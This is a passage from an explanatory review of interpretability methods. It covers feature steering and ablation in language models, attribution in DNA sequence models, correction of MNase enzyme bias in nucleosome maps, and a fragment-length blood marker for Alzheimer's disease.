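Steering with one fixed direction works best if the direction has a similar effect on every input. Hoang and colleagues tested whether features from three kinds of autoencoder have such consistent effects in Gemma-2-2B. They removed one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. A feature had a consistent effect if these changes always pointed the same way.

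One set of features came from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. The model clearly used these features. In one case, removing nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine similarly active control features left it at 93.6 percent on average. Removing the task features hurt performance more than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder.

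Yet only 3 of the 239 features selected for these tasks had a consistent direction of effect. Another 74 had diffuse effects, 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions, and 159 didn't fit any of these patterns. The lack of a consistent direction makes sense for copying, since a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote a different word each time.

More surprisingly, features for facts weren't much better. Hoang and colleagues selected features that help the model connect cities with countries. Of the 10,632 that were active in enough contexts to test, only 25 had effects in a single consistent direction. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the autoencoder, had effects that varied within a few dimensions or showed weaker structure of this kind. A feature can therefore contribute to a model's answers and still be a poor way to control them.

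The same test would need adjustment for scientific networks. Strengthening a hurricane feature changes the wind over Florida in one forecast and over Japan in another, so comparing the two maps directly would show no shared direction. Researchers would have to measure the changes relative to the storm's centre. The effects might well then be more consistent than those of a word-copying feature.

The effect of a feature can also change with the strength of the edit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose most activating texts were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. When the feature was strengthened, the disclaimers disappeared at the highest strength. At half that strength, the model sounded like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those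 answers were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, weakening a similar feature made the model speak as a collective "we", and the answers stayed coherent.

A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent switch. This doesn't show that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text degraded before the edits were strong enough to change its style. It is therefore better to test several strengths, as MacMillan and Ouellette did with Hurricane Ida, than to confirm a label at one.

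Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three Qwen features. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three together replaced much of the content with placeholders in 7 of 72 answers. Edits along random directions that distorted the activations equally did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers, so the size of the edit can't explain the damage. A test that removes one feature at a time could have missed the role these three share.

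Random directions also did damage, reducing the variety of words in the answers by about a third. Standard checks for repetitive or very short text can miss this. Similarly, a weather forecast could pass a check on global averages but lose detail in individual storms.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether one can identify well-behaved features without first steering with each of them. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four language models and measured each feature's consistency and collateral change. Consistency is the similarity between a feature's effect in one context and its average effect, where 1 is perfect. Collateral change is the number of later features that changed noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

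Duan then tried to predict consistency and the number of later features affected from properties that one can calculate beforehand, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features and how directly it affects the output tokens. The predictions were moderately good. Their rank correlation with the measured values ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 for consistency and from 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features affected.

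For a more practical test, Duan chose from each model 25 to 32 features that should behave well and an equal number that should behave badly, then steered with them in new contexts. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Consistency: predicted good | Consistency: predicted bad | Collateral change: predicted good | Collateral change: predicted bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
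| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68* | 0.71* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174* | 0.214* | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220* | 0.212* | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The predictions helped with both measures only in GPT-2 Small, and the evidence there is weaker for collateral change than for the other measure. They reduced collateral change by about a quarter in Llama but by only 4 percent in Gemma. The most useful property also differed between models, so a rule learned on Llama can't be assumed to work on GraphCast.

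A researcher could still repeat the procedure on a scientific network by steering with a few hundred features, fitting the predictions and using them to screen the remaining features. But Duan didn't measure whether steering achieved anything useful, so a feature that consistently made storm forecasts worse, with few side effects, would count as well behaved.

### The best-supported method for each task

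The strength of evidence in this table refers to language models. The last column gives the main reason for caution in science.

| Task | Best-supported method | Strength of evidence | Caution for science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown concepts | Sparse autoencoder, with checks on new data | Weak, because the benchmarks mostly tested known concepts | Older unsupervised methods sometimes do as well |
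| Detecting known concepts | Ordinary probe or difference of means | Strong, from 113 datasets and AxBench | Many quantities are continuous, and some have few reliable labels |
| Establishing use | Ablation with matched controls, using gradients to choose what to remove | Moderate, from a few models and mostly simple tasks | Large or repeated edits can make gradients unreliable |
| Changing output | Prompting, then fine-tuning | Strong for adding a topic to text | Most scientific networks have no prompt, so the main comparisons are fine-tuning, changing the input and correcting the output |

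## Checking explanations against nature

Even a well-controlled ablation shows only that a network uses a feature, not that the feature reflects nature. For instance, if a weather model relied on a quirk of ERA5, ablating the feature that represents the quirk would still worsen its predictions of ERA5.

Researchers need evidence from outside the network to find out whether an explanation holds in nature. The easiest source to obtain is an independent dataset, ideally from a different instrument or group of patients. It can expose quirks of the first dataset, but not flaws that both share. PolarBERT's uncertainty head, for example, has so far passed tests only on simulated events. Matching features to database annotations is also an outside check, but it can only confirm what biologists have already recorded.

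A new experiment provides stronger evidence, because the researcher changes something in nature and sees whether the predicted effect follows. The CRISPRi data that Kendiukhov used to test Geneformer come from such experiments.

Researchers can also turn an explanation into a simple model and test it without the network. If a weather network seems to rely on warm water to predict which storms will intensify, a formula based on water temperature should predict some of the intensification in new storms. Success would show that the explanation is useful for prediction, but not that the network works this way or that warm water causes the intensification.

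### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. A common rule, the Shapley value, adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages that change over every possible order.

Suppose a DNA model predicts 0 for a scrambled sequence, 1 if only base A is in place, 0 if only base B is, and 4 if both are. Adding A first changes the prediction by 1, and adding it second changes it by 4, so A's share is the average, 2.5. Adding B first changes the prediction by 0, and adding it second changes it by 3, so B's share is 1.5. The two shares add up to the full change of 4.

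A real model may take 3,000 bases as input, far too many to try every order of adding them. DeepSHAP, a widely used method, approximates the result by comparing the sequence with shuffled copies of itself.

Many DNA models predict a separate value for each position along the sequence. Researchers usually attribute a summary of these values, such as their total. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, attribute each position separately. Their method, PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution), calculates $P_{i\to j}$, the contribution of base $i$ to the prediction at position $j$:

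$$\sum_i P_{i\to j} = f_j(\text{sequence}) - f_j(\text{shuffled sequence})$$

Here $f_j$ is the prediction at position $j$. The result is a grid that traces each prediction back to all the bases that can affect it.

Keeping the positions separate reveals effects that cancel out in the total. In a model of how accessible DNA is in fruit-fly embryos, a repeated "CA" sequence lowers the predicted accessibility over about 50 bases and raises it slightly on either side. Attribution of the total showed no signal at the repeat. When the researchers replaced 712 such repeats with random bases in the model's input, the predicted dip flattened but the total stayed about the same. This test confirms the effect in the model but doesn't show whether it occurs in flies.

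A referee in the *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that PISA is just DeepSHAP without the usual final summing. The researchers agreed that the algorithm is "computationally trivial" and that the novelty lies in the idea and its uses.

Attributions also depend on how the method divides credit among the inputs. *Supplementary Information for Positional Interpretation of Cis-Regulatory Code and Nucleosome Organization* (2026) compares DeepSHAP with a method that mutates one base at a time. Both find the same short sequence patterns, or motifs, but the mutation method gives less weight to long stretches where each base has a tiny effect but the combined effect is large.

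### An enzyme's preference in the data

In cells with a nucleus, DNA winds around clusters of proteins, about 150 bases to each cluster. These spools, called nucleosomes, help determine which parts of the DNA other proteins can reach. Biologists map them with an enzyme called MNase, which digests exposed DNA and leaves the wrapped fragments for sequencing.

MNase cuts some sequences, especially those rich in A and T, more readily than others. Chung, Dunkel and colleagues showed in *The Effect of Micrococcal Nuclease Digestion on Nucleosome Positioning Data* (2010) that this bias strongly affects both the data and the models that predict nucleosome positions from sequence.

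McAnany and colleagues trained a network on MNase data from yeast to predict two separate profiles, one for where the left ends of the fragments fall and one for the right ends. The predicted and measured profiles had a correlation of about 0.8 on validation data, but some of this accuracy came from learning the enzyme's preference. In the PISA grid, the strongest contributions formed a narrow diagonal band, meaning that bases mostly affected predictions within a few positions. A base that helps to position a whole nucleosome should have a wider effect.

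To isolate the preference, the researchers reasoned that a base that positions a nucleosome should affect both ends of the fragment equally, while a base that attracts the enzyme should affect only the nearby end. For a base near the left end, subtraction then leaves the enzyme's share:

$$P^{\text{left}}_{i\to j} - P^{\text{right}}_{i\to j+179} = \text{enzyme's contribution}$$

The 179 is the distance in bases at which the two grids matched best. If a base contributes 0.9 to the left end and 0.2 to the right end, the enzyme accounts for the difference, 0.7. Adding up these differences at each position gives a profile of the enzyme's preference.

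### Retraining without the bias

The researchers then removed the bias in three steps:

1. They trained one network on the enzyme profile and froze its weights.
2. They trained a second network on the real data, adding the two networks' outputs before comparing them with the measurements.
3. They used the second network alone to study nucleosomes.

The outputs are logarithms of probabilities, so adding them multiplies the effects. If the enzyme makes a fragment end twice as likely at some position and a nucleosome makes it three times as likely, the data show a sixfold increase. The first network already accounts for the factor of two, so the second only has to learn the factor of three.

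This approach modifies the model through its data and training, without editing any activations. Finding and ablating features for the enzyme's preference would leave in place any part of the preference that those features missed. With retraining, learning the preference no longer reduces the training loss much. Retraining requires more computation, since applying PISA to the whole yeast genome took several days on three specialised processors, but about 1,500 regions were enough to train the enzyme network.

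To measure the remaining bias, McAnany and colleagues averaged the PISA contributions at each distance from the diagonal. The peak was 0.87 without correction and 0.03 with their correction. A correction based on DNA stripped of its proteins left a peak of 0.23, and an existing statistical tool left 0.07. The measure somewhat favours their method, since they used PISA both to build the correction and to score it.

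A more serious risk is that the correction also removes biological signal. A nucleosome can partly unwrap, so a base may affect only one end of the fragment for biological reasons, and the subtraction would remove this effect as if it were bias. After a referee raised this problem, the researchers trained enzyme networks only on regions with very uniform fragment lengths, and the correction hardly changed. The enzyme network's average predictions were also nearly flat around the starts of genes, where real nucleosomes form a regular pattern. Together, these results are good evidence that the correction removed little biological signal in yeast, though partly unwrapped nucleosomes could be a bigger problem in other organisms.

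### Nucleosomes and chromatin boundaries

The uncorrected network had learned motifs that matter to nucleosomes, but they were hard to distinguish from the many motifs related to the enzyme. The corrected network made the nucleosome motifs easier to find. The strongest were the binding sites of two proteins, Abf1 and Reb1. Each site affects a stretch of about 750 bases, or four to five nucleosomes. Weaker motifs included CGCG and runs of A, which the researchers mapped at 12,791 places.

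Biologists already knew that these motifs affect nucleosomes, so finding them again was mainly a check on the model. The new findings from the model were where the motifs act and how far their effects reach. In another check, the researchers inserted a sequence that positions nucleosomes strongly in a test tube. The model predicted only a small effect, which agrees with earlier observations in living cells.

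Some motifs affected nucleosomes mostly on one side, as if something blocked their influence on the other. To look for such barriers, McAnany and colleagues inserted a motif at every position in the genome and compared the predicted changes on its left and right:

$$L = E_{\text{left}} - E_{\text{right}}$$

They placed a barrier wherever $L$ switched from positive to negative. A motif to the left of a barrier mainly affects nucleosomes further left, and a motif to the right mainly affects nucleosomes further right. They found 4,498 barriers using four motifs.

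Micro-C is an experiment that records which parts of the DNA touch each other in the folded genome. Its data divide chromatin, the DNA together with its packaging proteins, into domains whose parts mostly touch each other. Half of the boundaries between these domains lay within 87 bases of a predicted barrier. Random points were about ten times further from one.

The network was not trained on Micro-C data, so this is evidence that the barriers reflect something in the cell. But both barriers and boundaries tend to lie at promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells begin to read a gene, so a method that only marked promoters might also have done better than random points. Comparing the barriers with randomly chosen promoters would show how much the model adds.

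A referee also called the reasoning circular, because strong positioning motifs such as Abf1 sites would resist being overridden. The researchers replied that most barriers have no site for Abf1, Reb1 or Rsc3 (the protein that recognises CGCG) nearby. Many have several runs of A instead, and nobody knows how these form a boundary.

They also claim that the barriers are more precise than Micro-C boundaries, because Abf1 motifs cluster about twice as tightly around them. This is weaker evidence, because the barriers come from a model that has learned the effects of those motifs. Deleting the runs of A at a predicted barrier and repeating Micro-C would test the idea directly.

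### Editing the yeast

The researchers did test some of the model's predictions in living yeast. They used a search algorithm to look for up to three mutations that would move a nucleosome off a particular protein-binding site near the gene *PHO5*. In the design they chose, two of the mutations created a new Abf1 site. When they made these mutations in yeast and mapped its nucleosomes, the target nucleosome had moved as predicted. They again used MNase, but on both edited and unedited yeast, so its biases should largely cancel out.

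The researchers also tested two other designs after a referee asked how many they had tried. One agreed with the prediction, but for the other the model had wrongly predicted a stable nucleosome. They couldn't make the edit for a fourth design. The press release from the Stowers Institute for Medical Research (2026), where most of the team works, says simply that the predictions worked. Two successes in three tests are encouraging but leave the success rate very uncertain.

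The experiment also tests the model more than the explanation, because the algorithm only searched for mutations that gave the desired output, which it could have done even if the model were a black box. The researchers accept this and describe the experiment as validating the corrected model, not PISA. It does support one part of the explanation, because adding an Abf1 site moved a nucleosome in a living cell.

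### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a foundation model with 7 billion weights. Its input is these fragments and their methylation, a chemical mark that helps control genes. A classifier then combines Pleiades's activations from many fragments to predict whether a person has Alzheimer's disease.

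*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a January 2026 company report by Goodfire and Prima Mente, tries to explain these predictions. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and expertise and presents the project as a customer story on its website, so both companies benefit from a positive result.

Probes could read both the methylation and the length of a fragment from the last layer of Pleiades. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate which features mattered most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

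A link between fragment length and disease is biologically plausible. Nucleosomes protect DNA from being cut, so many fragments are about 167 bases long, the length of DNA around one nucleosome plus a short linker. Disease could change how cells die or package their DNA, and so change the fragment lengths.

To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate features for only 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. The researchers resampled these people 100 times and kept the 11 features selected in at least 90 of the samples. They fitted a logistic regression on these features and tested it on 25 people from another cohort, which differed from the first in age and in how doctors had diagnosed Alzheimer's. They did the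 same for methylation and for the estimated mix of cell types the DNA came from.

| Information used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

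With so many candidates and so few people, a good score on the original 81 would have meant little, so the separate cohort is essential. But 25 people are too few for a precise result. For fragment length, the interval runs from barely better than chance to almost perfect, and it overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation. It is therefore plausible but uncertain that length generalises better than methylation. The differences between 0.78, 0.83 and 0.84 are too small to interpret.

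The simple model tests whether fragment length predicts the disease, not whether Pleiades relies on it. The evidence that Pleiades relies on it comes from the gradient analysis, and the report doesn't describe an ablation with matched controls. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths, and the team drew on that work when choosing its measures, so the idea didn't come from Pleiades alone. Goodfire's term for the contribution, "hypothesis triage", seems fair. It means that the analysis helped decide which of many possible signals to test first.

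GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports an 89 percent success rate for the full Pleiades model in detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. This figure can't be compared with an AUROC for Alzheimer's alone, so it doesn't show how much less accurate the simple model is.

Fragment lengths may also depend on how laboratories process the blood. Wang and colleagues (2025, *Genome Biology*) write that sample preparation is widely recognised as a possible confounder for such markers, but that its effects have not been thoroughly studied. If a laboratory processed patients' samples differently from those of healthy people, a classifier could detect the difference in processing. The second cohort makes this less likely, unless both cohorts had the same problem.

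The classifier did no better than chance on a Parkinson's dataset (AUROC 0.51), which Goodfire takes as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the classifier might also have failed because the samples in that dataset differed in some other way. Testing it on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients whose blood went through the same laboratory would separate these explanations.

Goodfire acknowledges that the samples were small and the results possibly confounded, and said in January that tests in larger cohorts were under way. No independent replication or detailed outside critique seems to have appeared yet. A convincing follow-up would fix the 11 measures and their weights in advance, then apply them to several hundred new people whose samples were all processed the same way. A good result would establish a useful marker, but biologists would still have to study the cells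 that release the DNA to learn why the lengths differ.
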